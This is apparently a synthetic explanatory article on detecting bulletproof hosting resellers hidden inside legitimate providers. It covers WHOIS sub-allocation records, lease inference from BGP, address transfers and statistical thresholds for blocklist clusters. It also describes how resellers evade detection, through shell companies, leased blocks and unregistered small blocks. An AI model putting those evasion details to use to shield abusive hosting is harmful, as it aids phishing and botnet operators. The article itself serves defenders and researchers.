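# Detecting bulletproof hosting resellers inside legitimate provider networks

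## What is a bulletproof hosting reseller, and why is it hard to see?

Bulletproof hosting is server space sold on the understanding that the seller will tolerate abuse by its customers, or protect them when others complain. Criminals rent it for the parts of their work that have to stay online, such as phishing pages and the command servers that control infected computers. Some bulletproof hosts own their networks, but many are resellers, which rent servers or IP addresses from an ordinary company, the upstream provider, and rent them out to their own customers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *“Bulletproof” hosting providers* (2025) lists legitimate hosting companies, data centres and internet service providers among the firms that bulletproof hosts rent from. Those firms also have honest customers, often at neighbouring addresses.

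### One server and the records around it

Every machine on the public internet is reachable at an IP address, and companies hold addresses in contiguous blocks. A larger number after the slash in a block's name means a smaller block. A /24 holds 256 addresses, a /27 holds 32 and a /29 holds eight.

In *Under the Shadow of Sunshine*, Alrwais, Liao and colleagues tested how hard it is to become a reseller. They bought a domain name, made up a name and address, got a working phone number, and applied to two providers' reseller programmes. One provider verified the phone number by text message, and the other called, mostly to make a sales pitch. They had servers within days. ColoCrossing, an American provider, charged them $79 a month for one server and a /29 block of IP addresses. One person can run such a business, because off-the-shelf software costing about $15 a month handles sign-ups, billing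 and support.

Providers such as ColoCrossing get blocks of addresses from five regional internet registries, which receive large ranges from a global body, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. The registries keep a public record of the holders, called WHOIS (RDAP is the newer protocol for querying it). A provider can register a smaller block of its addresses separately, often for a customer, and this record is called a sub-allocation. In May 2016 the researchers' purchase appeared in the WHOIS of ARIN, the North American registry, as 198.46.154.88/29, with an organisation entry for their invented company. The provider decides whether a reseller gets such an entry.

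An autonomous system (AS) is a network, or a group of networks under one operator, that uses the protocol BGP to announce its own routes to the rest of the internet. The researchers' entry gave AS 36352, ColoCrossing's number, as the origin. Most networks ignore BGP announcements for anything smaller than a /24, so a reseller with eight addresses has no route of its own, and its traffic arrives from ColoCrossing.

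Suppose the reseller rents its server to a customer, the tenant, who puts a phishing page on it. The tenant registers a domain name and points it at the server's address through DNS, the system that translates names into addresses. Sensors around the internet log these translations in an archive called passive DNS, which records when each pair of name and address was first and last seen. If somebody reports the page, the address may end up on a blocklist, a published list of addresses, address blocks or domains that its compilers judge malicious. An investigator can learn the provider from BGP, the page's domain name from passive DNS and the complaint from the blocklist. The reseller appears only in WHOIS, and only if the provider filled it in, while the tenant's name appears in none of these sources.

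### Three forms of bulletproof hosting

The earliest bulletproof hosts served criminals from their own networks. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) gives McColo and the Russian Business Network as the famous cases. Complaining to such a host was pointless, so defenders began to judge whole networks. Reputation systems such as BGP Ranking and ASwatch scored autonomous systems, and defenders could block the worst outright. Some of these hosts also lost their connections when other networks refused to carry their traffic.

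Resellers evaded abuse scores for whole networks because a few dozen bad addresses barely change the score of a large legitimate network. When Alrwais and colleagues took 30,000 blocklisted addresses from three days in July 2016, only 50 (0.17%) were in autonomous systems that scored as bulletproof. Their cut-off was strict (the average score of the hundred worst networks), so it probably missed some rogue networks, but the share is still very small. To find resellers, researchers instead looked inside the provider's network for sub-allocations with an unusual concentration of abuse.

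The third form is a marketplace. The documented case is MaxiDed, which Dutch and Thai police shut down in 2018. Independent sellers list servers at many upstream providers and state in each listing which kinds of abuse they permit, and the marketplace takes a fee. The tenant usually gets an address that is still registered to the upstream provider, so a search for bad sub-allocations will find little.

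"Bulletproof" is now a loose description, because the upstream provider can shut the server down. When that happens, the tenant loses the money paid in advance and rents another cheap server. Noroozian and colleagues suggest "agile abuse enabler" as a better name, though they keep the old one.

*The anatomy of bulletproof hosting* (Arnold, 2025), written for the blocklist publisher Spamhaus, reports that most of the active hosts Spamhaus tracks now spread their business over separate companies, though some still run their own networks. It compares two hosts from the Netherlands. One owned its data centre and held its addresses directly from RIPE NCC, the European registry. The other, now defunct, kept its servers in another company's data centre, leased addresses from several brokers (firms that rent out or sell address blocks) and traded through a disposable American shell company with anonymous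 directors. When someone complains about a host of the second kind, the data centre refers them to its customer, who refers them to the server's owner, who has only an e-mail address and a cryptocurrency wallet for the tenant. If a broker ends the lease, the host finds another broker.

### Between the network and the address

A defender who blocks all of ColoCrossing to stop one reseller also cuts off everyone else who rents there. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, warns against this harm. Blocking only the phishing page's address harms hardly anyone but does little good, because the reseller moves the tenant to another address.

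Alrwais and colleagues propose a "middle ground" of finding all the addresses a provider has given to one reseller and judging them together. In the example, there are eight. Blocking all eight covers any address the tenant moves to within the block, without affecting the rest of ColoCrossing. In 2016, the only blocklist they knew of that covered blocks of addresses was Spamhaus' Edrop list. Spamhaus staff compiled it by hand, and it held just 101 blocks over nine months.

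Blocklisting a reseller's address block can also harm innocent customers. Some of the reseller's current customers may be honest, and a bad reseller can give up the block, leaving the next holder with the listing. *Bulletproof Hosting* (Arnold, 2026) describes brokers who exploit this by leasing listed blocks to new, unsuspecting customers, apparently to pressure Spamhaus into removing the entry.

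### Complicit, negligent or hacked

Three kinds of reseller can look the same from outside when their IP address blocks are full of phishing pages: one who invited the criminals, one who never checks who is signing up, and an honest one whose customers run outdated software that criminals broke into.

Some hosts are openly complicit, such as Virtualine, whose website US authorities seized in October 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), Virtualine told a user of a crime forum that its servers were available for all illegal activities except child content and terrorism. It also advertised a protection plan under which, if it received an official police request about a customer, it would move the customer's servers to "another shell company not affiliated with Virtualine". Prosecutors say it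 did not keep even to its stated exceptions, and continued to host a site with sexual images of minors after notices from police in three countries. The evidence of intent in this case comes from advertisements and correspondence, which a network scan would not find.

Negligence is probably more common than complicity, at least among upstream providers. Spamhaus counts the command servers of botnets (networks of infected machines) by hosting network. Its *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) attributes high counts to poor vetting of customers or a failure to make resellers vet theirs, and describes owners or staff who knowingly take criminals' money as an infrequent worst case. Price also matters, because very cheap servers attract both legitimate and malicious users, as the *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) observed.

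Resellers are even harder to identify when criminals sell access to hacked machines. The company in the WHOIS record is then a victim, not the seller. Alrwais and colleagues count this trade as a fragile kind of bulletproof hosting, because it lasts only until the owner or the provider notices.

A hosting company's response to complaints is more informative than the abuse itself. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016) describes a range, from vigilant providers who often remove malicious content within hours, through slow and selective ones, to bulletproof hosts who seem to ignore every notice. Arnold finds a similar split in the letters that follow a Spamhaus listing. Legitimate firms reply quickly and explain what went wrong and what they have changed, while rogue brokers stall or reply after the bad customer has left.

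The internet-scanning company Censys reported in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that half of the malicious activity from well-known bulletproof networks had stopped after 43 days, compared with 10 days for virtual servers in ordinary clouds. Those bulletproof hosts had their own networks, though. A reseller's tenant who discards servers every week or two would look much like the cloud group, so malicious activity that ends quickly at one address doesn't show that the reseller is legitimate.

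Raw counts of botnet command servers are weak evidence that a host is bulletproof, because a large legitimate provider can have more of them than a smaller bulletproof host. For January to June 2026, Spamhaus listed 1,017 newly observed command servers at DigitalOcean, a mainstream cloud company, and 77 in its separate count of active ones. The figures were 382 and 16 for a far smaller network listed as virtualine.org, apparently the host that advertised to criminals and whose website the US later seized.

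### Recall, false positives and false discoveries

Any method that flags network blocks will make mistakes, and three measures describe them. Recall is the share of bad blocks that the method flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless blocks that it flags. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged blocks that are harmless, and it matters most to a company about to block something.

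If 100 of 10,000 blocks are bad, a method with 90% recall and a false positive rate of only 1% will flag 90 of the bad blocks and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. More than half of the 189 flagged blocks are therefore harmless, a false discovery rate of 52%.

Nothing about the method has to change for that figure to move. It depends on how rare bad blocks are:

| Bad blocks among 10,000 | Bad blocks flagged | Harmless blocks flagged | False discovery rate |
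|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 92% |

If *p* is the share of blocks that are bad, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the false discovery rate is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*]. Researchers usually test a method on blocks whose status they already know, and bad blocks tend to be much more common in such a collection than on the internet at large. A method with a 1% false discovery rate on a collection that is half bad can therefore flag mostly false positives in real use.

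### The market in 2026

Police action and sanctions severely disrupted established bulletproof hosts between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Intel 471, a company that monitors criminal forums, reports in *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) that the US sanctioned Aeza Group in July 2025. In November, the US, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, the company of a veteran host known as yalishanda. By the end of April 2026, yalishanda was under house arrest in Moscow and his service had collapsed. Smaller newcomers have taken on the established hosts' customers, and Intel 471 describes the market as more fragmented than before.

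In *A Bulletproof Business?*, Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric (2026) ran a text classifier over 1.1 million messages sent in 167 criminal Telegram communities between January 2023 and March 2025. The classifier labelled about 19% of the messages as advertisements for infrastructure such as hosting or mail servers, and 38% of those advertisements as claiming to offer bulletproof service. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that roughly 77% of the bulletproof labels were correct. One community accounted for half of the infrastructure advertisements, so the percentages depend heavily on that community.

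Intel 471 also reports that bulletproof hosts now typically rent criminals disposable virtual private servers (software-defined slices of a physical machine that each work like a separate server) in cloud infrastructure, where the criminals blend in with ordinary customers and change IP addresses often. The US Treasury Department said in 2025 that the company Funnull bought IP addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and sold them to criminals for scam sites. Sophos' *Malicious use of virtual machine infrastructure* describes bulletproof sellers who lease out virtual machines made with a legitimate management program that thousands of honest hosts also use.

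Spamhaus' figures only partly fit this account. Amazon, Microsoft and the German provider Hetzner were among the twenty networks with the most new botnet command servers in the first half of 2026, but each had fewer than in the previous six months. Stark Industries, a bulletproof host with its own network, ranked second. ColoCrossing, which had rented the researchers their eight addresses ten years earlier, ranked third. It had dropped off the list of networks with the most active command servers, which suggests that it now removes them faster, though it evidently doesn't keep their operators from signing up.

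## What do registration records show about who holds a block of addresses?

A block of addresses usually passes through at least two companies before a reseller gets it, and each handover should leave a record in WHOIS. That public record shows that a provider gave, for example, eight of its addresses to somebody else, and sometimes identifies the recipient. But providers write most of these records themselves, and the registries do little to check them.

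### From registry to customer

The registry gives a large block to a provider, which can then split it and register each piece. RIPE NCC calls such a provider a local internet registry (LIR) and gives its block the status ALLOCATED PA, where PA means "provider aggregatable". AFRINIC (2026), the African registry, uses the same labels. It defines SUB-ALLOCATED PA as a block that an LIR has passed to a customer who is also an internet provider, for further distribution, and ASSIGNED PA as addresses that an LIR uses on its own infrastructure or gives to its customers.

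ARIN's *Number Resource Policy Manual* (2025) has other names for the same steps. A reallocation gives a customer addresses to distribute to others, and a reassignment gives a customer addresses for its exclusive use.

| Handover | RIPE NCC status | ARIN term |
|---|---|---|
| Registry to provider | ALLOCATED PA | Allocation |
| Provider to a customer who will pass addresses on | SUB-ALLOCATED PA | Reallocation |
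| Provider to a customer who will use them | ASSIGNED PA | Reassignment |
| Provider to many customers, in one record | AGGREGATED-BY-LIR (since 2024) | – |

A reseller passes addresses on, so its block should be registered as SUB-ALLOCATED PA or as a reallocation. ColoCrossing correctly registered the researchers' eight addresses as "reallocated". But an investigator can't find resellers just by searching for that label, because its accuracy depends entirely on the provider.

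ARIN requires a provider to register every reallocation or reassignment of a /29 or more within seven days. The researchers bought a /29, the smallest block that must be registered. A reseller who rents a /30 (four addresses), or a few servers with one address each, can stay out of WHOIS without anyone breaking a rule. When registering a block, the provider must enter the customer's name. It must also enter a contact for a reallocation, but for a reassignment it adds one only if the customer asks or if another network will announce the block.

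The European registration rules come from RIPE, the open community that sets policy for the registry, RIPE NCC. The rules set no minimum block size. The database held 546,402 records for single addresses in August 2023, according to a policy proposal that includes an analysis by the registry (RIPE, 2023). A customer organisation that runs a network on public addresses should appear in the database with its own contact details. If the customer is a private individual, the provider can enter its own details instead.

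### From nine million records to a list of owners

Alrwais and colleagues needed a list of the blocks that providers had handed on, to feed a classifier that judges whole blocks. They built it in five steps:

1. **Download the records.** All five registries give out bulk copies of WHOIS on request, and together these held about nine million address records. Only ARIN and APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry, supplied everything. The other three left out some names, e-mail details or links between records, which the researchers filled in with daily RDAP queries.
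2. **Build a tree.** Except at ARIN, a record doesn't name the larger block that it came from. The researchers worked this out from the addresses: if all of one block's addresses lie inside another block, the larger one is its parent.
3. **Mark the sub-allocations.** Any block with a parent counts, whatever its label.
4. **Strip the shared details.** The researchers collected every name, e-mail address, street address and phone number attached to a block, and deleted those that also appeared on any of its parents. If an e-mail address, a person or an organisation remained, the block had an owner of its own. Otherwise they treated it as managed by the parent.
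5. **Merge the owners.** One reseller can have many entries, so they joined owners who shared an e-mail address, an e-mail domain, or an organisation's name or database key.

For example, the researchers bought the block 198.46.154.88/29, which runs from 198.46.154.88 to 198.46.154.95. All eight addresses lie inside a larger ColoCrossing block, its parent, so the /29 is a sub-allocation. Its record points to an organisation with the key SERVI-139, the researchers' invented company. ColoCrossing's own records don't contain that organisation, so it remains after the fourth step and the procedure treats it as the owner. If ColoCrossing had entered only its own details, no organisation would have remained, and the procedure would have attributed the block to ColoCrossing.

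The fifth step matters because the researchers' other provider, Voxility, also registered their purchase in WHOIS, but under a new organisation entry with the same details. The purchase was a server and a /28 (16 addresses) in Europe for $215 a month. Anyone who compared only the database keys, and not the details, would mistake one company for two.

Merging can also combine records that belong to unrelated owners. Thousands of people have Gmail addresses, so for popular mail services the researchers compared full addresses instead of domains. They also discarded the 5% of e-mail addresses that appeared most often, since many providers list the same administrator or account manager on every customer's record. Merging mistakes didn't affect the classifier, because it didn't use the merged owners.

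Resellers reuse their details. Among the blocks the classifier later flagged, the average owner had eight separate WHOIS entries. But the method only catches resellers who reuse something. The researchers could easily have made up a second identity for Voxility, which would have left nothing to merge.

Companies with common ownership can also look separate. When the researchers bought a reseller package from Hudson Valley Host and paid in Bitcoin, the invoice listed the vendor as Velocity Servers, ColoCrossing's parent company, at ColoCrossing's address. Two more hosts, ServerMania and Chicago VPS, had the same e-mail address in their WHOIS records as Hudson Valley Host. Merging records by e-mail address would link the three hosts, but the researchers needed the invoice to link Hudson Valley Host to Velocity Servers. They couldn't tell whether the arrangement was meant to evade reputation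 scores or was harmless.

The registries differed widely in how often a sub-allocation had an owner of its own. The shares here come from the researchers' daily counts in 2015 and 2016:

| Registry | Sub-allocations | With their own owner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPE NCC (Europe) | 4,000,000 | 2,200,000 | 55% |
| ARIN (North America) | 2,900,000 | 2,800,000 | 97% |
| APNIC (Asia-Pacific) | 928,000 | 462,000 | 50% |
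| LACNIC (Latin America) | 364,000 | 357,000 | 98% |
| AFRINIC (Africa) | 86,000 | 21,000 | 24% |

ARIN's 97% overstates how useful its records are, because an "owner" may be only a name. About half of the 19,000 owners of flagged blocks were private customers, whose records list a customer name but no contact information. ColoCrossing also sometimes put several resellers into one sub-allocation, so a block with a named owner may contain other resellers too.

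The tree is still easy to build. *The Multifractal IP Address Structure* (2025) used bulk records from four registries, containing about 8.7 million IPv4 entries. Around 89,000 of these were parents. The typical parent had four blocks directly beneath it, but 5% had 227 or more.

### Where the blocklisted addresses were

Alrwais and colleagues looked up 30,000 blocklisted addresses in the tree for July 2016. Only 19.7% were in blocks that the provider managed directly, and the other 80.3% were in sub-allocations. Clients of the provider managed 43% of the sub-allocated addresses, or about 35% of all the blocklisted addresses. Only 0.17% of the blocklisted addresses were in networks that scored as bulletproof, so the tree covered far more of them than a list of rogue networks did.

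For the remaining 65%, WHOIS listed only the provider. Some of those addresses may have belonged to resellers the provider hadn't registered, as usually happened with MaxiDed. A client listed in WHOIS is also not necessarily a reseller, let alone a complicit one.

The check also didn't measure what share of all hosting addresses lie in sub-allocations. If that share is 80%, bad addresses are no more common in sub-allocations than elsewhere. The table of owners doesn't provide the share, because it counts blocks of very different sizes rather than addresses. The 80.3% is therefore a good reason to search inside providers' networks, but only weak evidence that sub-allocations are more dangerous than other addresses.

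The researchers ran a similar test on 95 entries from Spamhaus' manually compiled Edrop list, which matched 164 blocks in WHOIS. All 164 were in legitimate providers' networks, and clients managed 73.7% of them. One would expect a higher share here because Edrop lists blocks that Spamhaus believes criminals control.

### What providers leave out

Missing registration records are evidently too common in Europe to be a sign of crime. In August 2023, 19,221 of the blocks that RIPE NCC had allocated, held by 10,052 LIRs, had no assignments registered under them, 18.4% more than in May 2021. Some of these LIRs may have had no customers to register. Alrwais and colleagues assume that providers register their resellers honestly. They suggest that if a provider stopped doing so, this might indicate complicity and even justify action against the whole provider, but the European data make that hard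 to accept.

One reason is that providers gain less from keeping customer records than they used to. To get more addresses from ARIN, a provider has to show that it has used at least 80% of those it holds, and customer records help to prove it. But ARIN now has only a waiting list, with a maximum of a /22 (1,024 addresses) per request. *Draft Policy ARIN-2024-10* acknowledged that providers had less motivation to register customers after the free addresses ran out, but noted that law enforcement and network operators still depend on the records.

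Even when a provider registers a customer, it can often leave out the customer's identity. RIPE NCC accepts the provider's contact details as the customer's if the two have agreed to this. Step four of the tree-building procedure would delete those details, so the block would appear to have no separate owner. This could explain much of the gap between RIPE NCC's 55% and ARIN's 97%.

ARIN's privacy rules let registrants hide less. If a residential customer has a /29 or larger, the provider can replace the customer's name with something like "Private Customer - XYZ Network" and the street address with "Private Residence". An organisation can hide most of its contacts from the public, but one must stay visible. Bulk copies of the database also omit the hidden contacts.

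ARIN does make some identity checks. According to its manual, it creates an organisation's entry only if an authorised representative asks and it can validate the organisation. For a reallocation, the customer must already have an entry with at least one validated contact. Each year ARIN also e-mails the contacts of organisations that hold reallocations and gives them 60 days to confirm their details. Under rules like these, a wholly invented company ought to have more trouble than the researchers had in 2016. A legally registered shell company with anonymous directors, like the one behind the defunct Dutch host that Spamhaus described, could presumably pass. A provider can also avoid most of these checks by filing a "simple" reassignment, which isn't linked to any organisation or contact in ARIN's database.

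### One record for many customers

RIPE NCC now also lets providers cover many IPv4 customers with a single record. The new status for this, AGGREGATED-BY-LIR, was in place by 1 July 2024 (Dall'Ara, 2024). The blocks must be contiguous and have the same purpose and contact details. One record for a /24 can cover 256 virtual machines rented by 256 different people.

The customers' blocks can differ in size, and the provider doesn't have to state any size. The public may therefore be unable to tell how many customers there are, or where one customer's addresses end and the next one's begin. RIPE NCC can ask for the number of assignments in an audit, but that won't help an outside investigator. The contact details must be valid for every customer in the record, so they will usually be the provider's. A reseller with eight addresses in such a /24 would be indistinguishable from its neighbours,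 since the tree would have one entry for all 256 addresses, with the provider as its only owner.

A reseller with its own network is still supposed to have its own record. RIPE's *Update about AGGREGATED-BY-LIR IPv4* (2023), a presentation of the proposal, mentions a concern that the change might indirectly weaken the rules on contacts. In its analysis of the proposal, RIPE NCC said that it couldn't enforce which contact details its members entered, and that the new status wouldn't change that.

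How much information an investigator loses under the new aggregated status depends on what the provider registered before. The old rules required a record for each customer, except for addresses that only connect a customer to the provider. Some cloud companies had stretched this exception to cover virtual machines and registered nothing for them. An aggregated record from such a company is an improvement, because it at least shows what the addresses are for. Investigators lose information when a provider that used to name each customer switches to the new status.

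### Leased addresses

ColoCrossing's reseller gets its addresses and its connection from the same company, whereas a customer that leases addresses gets its connection from a different company. A holder with spare addresses rents them out without an internet connection, and the customer either announces them from its own network or has a cloud provider announce them. *From Scarcity to Opportunity* (Degen, Du and colleagues, 2025) explains that leases can be as short as a month and that the registry doesn't have to process them, because the block stays in the holder's name. A bulletproof host can ruin one block's reputation and then lease a clean one.

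Li, Xu and Chung estimate in *The Threat Landscape of IP Leasing in the RPKI Era* that the number of leased blocks rose from about 35,000 to 45,000 in four years. In *IPv4 leasing transparency in the RIPE Database*, Kennedy examined the records for 50 leased blocks and found that only 26% had a contact for abuse complaints and more than half didn't identify who was operating the addresses. He asked RIPE's address policy group to consider a new status such as "LEASED PA". In May 2026, the group had two active proposals, neither of them about leasing, according to *RIPE 92 Policy Proposals* (2026) by the address broker IPv4.Global.

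It is unclear whether ARIN requires an address holder to register a lessee. Curran (2023), ARIN's chief executive, wrote to a network operators' mailing list that ARIN understands a "downstream" customer as one who buys connectivity. A lessee doesn't buy connectivity, so it may not count as downstream. He said that a clearer policy would be welcome, and left it to the community to decide what ARIN should do about those who don't comply.

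Researchers can find many leases anyway by comparing WHOIS with BGP. Du, Fontugne and colleagues (2024), in *Sublet Your Subnet*, also build a tree of nested blocks, but they look only at its top and bottom. For each block at the bottom, they find the AS that announces it and check whether that AS has any known business relationship with the company at the top. If it has none, they infer a lease.

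In the researchers' example, GCI Network holds 213.210.0.0/18 and announces it from AS 8851. The broker IPXO maintains the record for a smaller block inside it, 213.210.33.0/24, which AS 15169 announces. AS 15169 has no known relationship with AS 8851, so the researchers count the /24 as leased. They found 47,318 such blocks in April 2024, or 4.1% of all blocks announced in BGP.

The researchers tested the method on 9,478 blocks that brokers had leased out and 5,378 that five large internet providers used for their own customers. It found 82% of the leases, and 98% of the blocks it flagged were real leases. Most of the leases it missed were blocks that nobody was announcing at the time. Nearly all the false positives belonged to Vodafone, whose subsidiaries have separate networks that the data didn't connect. The 98% is probably too high for the internet as a whole, because the 47,318 blocks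 flagged there included 1,233 from PSINet, a defunct provider. The researchers concluded that most of these were mistakes, since their data had missed Cogent's takeover of PSINet.

Degen and colleagues tried the same method on blocks that had just disappeared from two brokers' marketplaces, and it identified 129 of 366 (35.2%) as leased. This figure doesn't measure recall, because an owner may have withdrawn a block without leasing it, or the new user may not have announced it yet.

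A more basic limitation for finding resellers is that Du and colleagues first discard every record smaller than a /24, so they would never see the eight addresses from ColoCrossing. They can still find a host that leases whole /24s and has them announced elsewhere.

A lease isn't strong evidence of abuse. Networks on a Spamhaus list of abusive ASes announced only 1.1% of the leased blocks, though that is about five times the 0.2% they announced of the others. Degen and colleagues found that leased blocks were 2.89 times as likely as others to appear in a broad collection of blocklists in February 2025. They also found that most brokers want proof of company ownership before they open an account, which is more than either hosting provider asked of the researchers in 2016. A broker may therefore know who its customer is even when WHOIS records don't show it.

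Use outside the issuing registry's region is weak evidence that a block is leased, even though many leased blocks end up far from that region. *WHEREIS* (2026) compared out-of-region blocks with the leases that Du and colleagues had inferred. Among ARIN blocks used entirely outside their region, 27.3% were leased, compared with none of the equivalent European, Asia-Pacific and Latin American blocks.

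### Transferred addresses

Holders can also sell their addresses outright. The registry has to process a sale, so sales are better documented than leases. RIPE NCC (2026) counted 1.9 million IPv4 addresses transferred in May 2026.

The reported date of a transfer often doesn't show when the block's user changed. *A First Look at the Misuse and Abuse of the IPv4 Transfer Market* (Giotsas, Livadariu and Gigis, 2020) compared almost 29,000 transferred blocks with routing data from the year before and after each transfer. For 65% of them, the reported date didn't match any change in the network that announced the block. In 15% of cases, the buyer had already been announcing the block a year earlier. Some of these mismatches are probably innocent, since nearly a third of the transfers were mergers or acquisitions, after which the same network may keep announcing the block.

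Transferred blocks were between 4 and 25 times as likely as others to contain a blocklisted address, depending on the type of abuse. Most of the listings came after the transfer, even for addresses that had been in use beforehand. An investigator who relies on the recorded transfer date could blame the seller for the buyer's customers, or the buyer for the seller's. Dated BGP announcements give a better idea of when a block changed hands, but they identify the network that carries the traffic, not the reseller who rents out the servers.

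## When does a cluster of malicious addresses point to the reseller?

Registration records can show where a reseller's block begins and ends, but not what its tenants do. To learn about their activity, an investigator can count how many of the block's addresses appear on blocklists. Chance and carelessness also produce clusters of malicious addresses, so the investigator has to rule them out before accusing the block's holder.

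### Bad neighbours

*Using uncleanliness to predict future botnet addresses* (Collins, Shimeall and colleagues) gave an early explanation of why malicious addresses cluster. Automated attacks eventually reach every public address, so whether a machine gets infected depends mostly on how well its owner defends it. A careless organisation will have several infected machines at nearby addresses and will be slow to clean them up. The paper calls such a network "unclean".

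If infected machines cluster together, they should occupy fewer address blocks than the same number of other machines. Researchers tested this with 621,861 addresses of infected machines (bots) from the first half of October 2006. They counted the blocks these addresses fell into, at every size from a /16 (65,536 addresses) down to a single address. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random samples of the same size from 47 million addresses that had exchanged data with a large network they monitored. The bots occupied fewer blocks than the random samples. The same was true of addresses that sent spam, scanned other machines or hosted phishing pages.

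They also tested whether a block's past abuse predicts its future abuse. They took 186 bots from May 2006 and counted how many of the blocks around them contained a malicious address in October. They did the same with 1,000 random sets of active addresses. They considered the old bots the better predictor at a given block size if the bots beat at least 95% of the random sets.

| Activity in October | Block sizes at which the May bots were the better predictor |
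|---|---|
| Bots | /20 to /25 |
| Spam | /19 to /32 |
| Scanning | /20 to /24 |
| Phishing pages | None |

In larger blocks the random addresses did better, because they were spread over more blocks and so hit something malicious more often.

The most important result for finding resellers is that bot addresses failed to predict phishing. An earlier list of 1,386 phishing addresses did predict later phishing, so phishing pages also return to the same blocks, but those blocks are different from the ones where bots are found. The researchers suggest that phishers may prefer proper web servers in data centres, while a bot can work from behind a firewall. A reseller's block is in a data centre, so an investigator should count its listings for phishing pages or command servers and give little weight to its listings for infected machines.

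Collins and colleagues also estimated the effect of the monitored network blocking all 173 /24s that contained a May bot. Over two weeks in October, 1,030 addresses in those blocks contacted the network. Of these, 287 were on one of the malicious lists, 35 looked innocent, and the other 708 had tried to connect without exchanging any data. The false discovery rate is 11% if those 708 are left out, 3% if they were all malicious, and 72% if they were all harmless, although the researchers found signs of suspicious behaviour among them.

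Blocking only the /26 around each bot would have affected one innocent address instead of 35, but it would have stopped only 81 of the 287 malicious ones. The trial's conditions also favored blocking, because about 70% of the bots were in Turkey and few addresses in the blocked ranges had a legitimate reason to contact the monitored network. A company with Turkish customers would have blocked more innocent users.

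In *Internet Bad Neighborhoods*, Moura compares malicious addresses to crime in cities, which happens in most places but is concentrated in a few. A computer is more likely to be malicious if those at nearby addresses are. According to the University of Twente's *Bad neighbourhoods on the internet are a real nuisance*, Moura found concentrations in ranges of similar addresses, at particular internet providers and in particular countries. *Internet Bad Neighborhoods Temporal Behavior* reports that 85% of the neighbourhoods that attacked more than once made their second attack soon after the first. This is useful for a spam filter, but the figure leaves out neighbourhoods that attacked only once, so an investigator can't use it to judge how often one attack is followed by another.

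Security companies still use the idea. Sophos, for example, has compared threat levels across the address ranges that different internet providers manage, since some providers work hard to keep a good reputation while bulletproof hosts welcome malicious customers. But Collins and colleagues explained clusters entirely by poor defences, without anyone wanting the criminals there, so a cluster alone is no better evidence of a complicit reseller than of a careless one.

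### Listed addresses divided by block size

The basic measure of a cluster is its density, the number of blocklisted addresses divided by the total in the block. Suppose a reseller rents a /27 from a provider that holds a /16, and twelve of the reseller's addresses are blocklisted but no others in the /16 are.

| Block that the investigator measures | Addresses | Listed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
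| The reseller's /27 | 32 | 12 | 37.5% |
| The /24 around it | 256 | 12 | 4.7% |
| The provider's /16 | 65,536 | 12 | 0.018% |

The reseller is easy to spot in the first row of the table but not in the last. Collins and colleagues used blocks of equal size because they didn't know where one network ended and the next began. A hosting provider can split a /24 into eight /27s for eight different customers, so blaming the whole /24 for one customer's abuse would also blame the other seven. *Sweeping the IP space* (2014) therefore examined the sub-allocations inside the blocks that networks announce in BGP. This only works if the provider has registered the /27. If one aggregated record covers the whole /24, the investigator has only the 4.7% figure for that block and has to guess where the boundary lies.

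Density is also a poor guide when a block is very small. One listed address in a /29 is a density of 12.5%, while three in a /27 are only 9.4%, yet the three are much stronger evidence. Even an address known for certain to be bad proves little about its block. When Alrwais and colleagues bought servers from bulletproof hosts to see which addresses they would get, one purchase led to a sub-allocation that belonged to Amazon, and they couldn't call the whole block malicious because of a single address.

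### Clusters that arise by chance

Some blocks will contain listed addresses even if the provider has no bad resellers. If a share *q* of the provider's addresses is listed, and the listings fall at random, the chance that a block of *n* addresses contains none of them is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Among *N* such blocks, the expected number with at least one listed address is *N*[1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ].

Suppose that 0.1% of the addresses in a /16 are listed, which is about 66. The /16 contains 2,048 blocks of size /27, and each has a 3.15% chance of containing a listed address, so about 65 blocks will contain one. An investigator who flagged every /27 with a listing would accuse about 65 customers at a provider where nobody had done anything unusual.

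The remedy is to require more listings. The chance that a block contains exactly *k* is C(*n*, *k*) *q*ᵏ(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* addresses out of *n*. Adding up these chances from *k* upwards and multiplying by the number of blocks gives the expected number of blocks that reach *k* by luck. For a /16 with 0.1% of its addresses listed, the results are:

| Block size | Blocks in the /16 | 1 or more listed | 2 or more | 3 or more | 4 or more | 5 or more |
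|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /29 | 8,192 | 65 | 0.23 | 0.0005 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
| /27 | 2,048 | 65 | 1.0 | 0.01 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
| /24 | 256 | 58 | 7.1 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

In a /16 with 0.1% of its addresses listed, a sensible threshold for a block is the smallest number of listed addresses that chance would produce in no more than about one in a hundred such networks. That is three for a /29 or a /27, and five for a /24. The threshold should rise with the provider's rate of abuse, so if 1% of its addresses are listed, a /27 needs six. It should also rise with the number of networks examined. Someone who examines a thousand /16s at the 0.1% rate will find about ten /27s that reach three by chance, and should probably require four.

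The twelve listed addresses in the earlier example pass easily when measured against either the /27 or the /24. But a provider with 0.1% of its addresses listed would have 66 in the whole /16, far more than twelve.

These thresholds assume that each address gets listed independently of the others, which is often false at a hosting company. Alrwais and colleagues got eight addresses with a single server from ColoCrossing. If criminals had broken into that server, all eight might have ended up on a blocklist, and the block would have looked like a bulletproof reseller's. A block that passes the threshold has more listings than chance can explain, but the cause could still be a single weak password. Counting separate servers or incidents is safer where the data allow it.

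### Scores for whole networks

FIRE was an early attempt to separate rogue networks from ones that criminals had merely broken into. Stone-Gross, Kruegel and colleagues, in *FIRE*, reasoned that honest companies remove malicious content within days, while rogue ones leave it up for weeks or months. They scored each AS in four steps:

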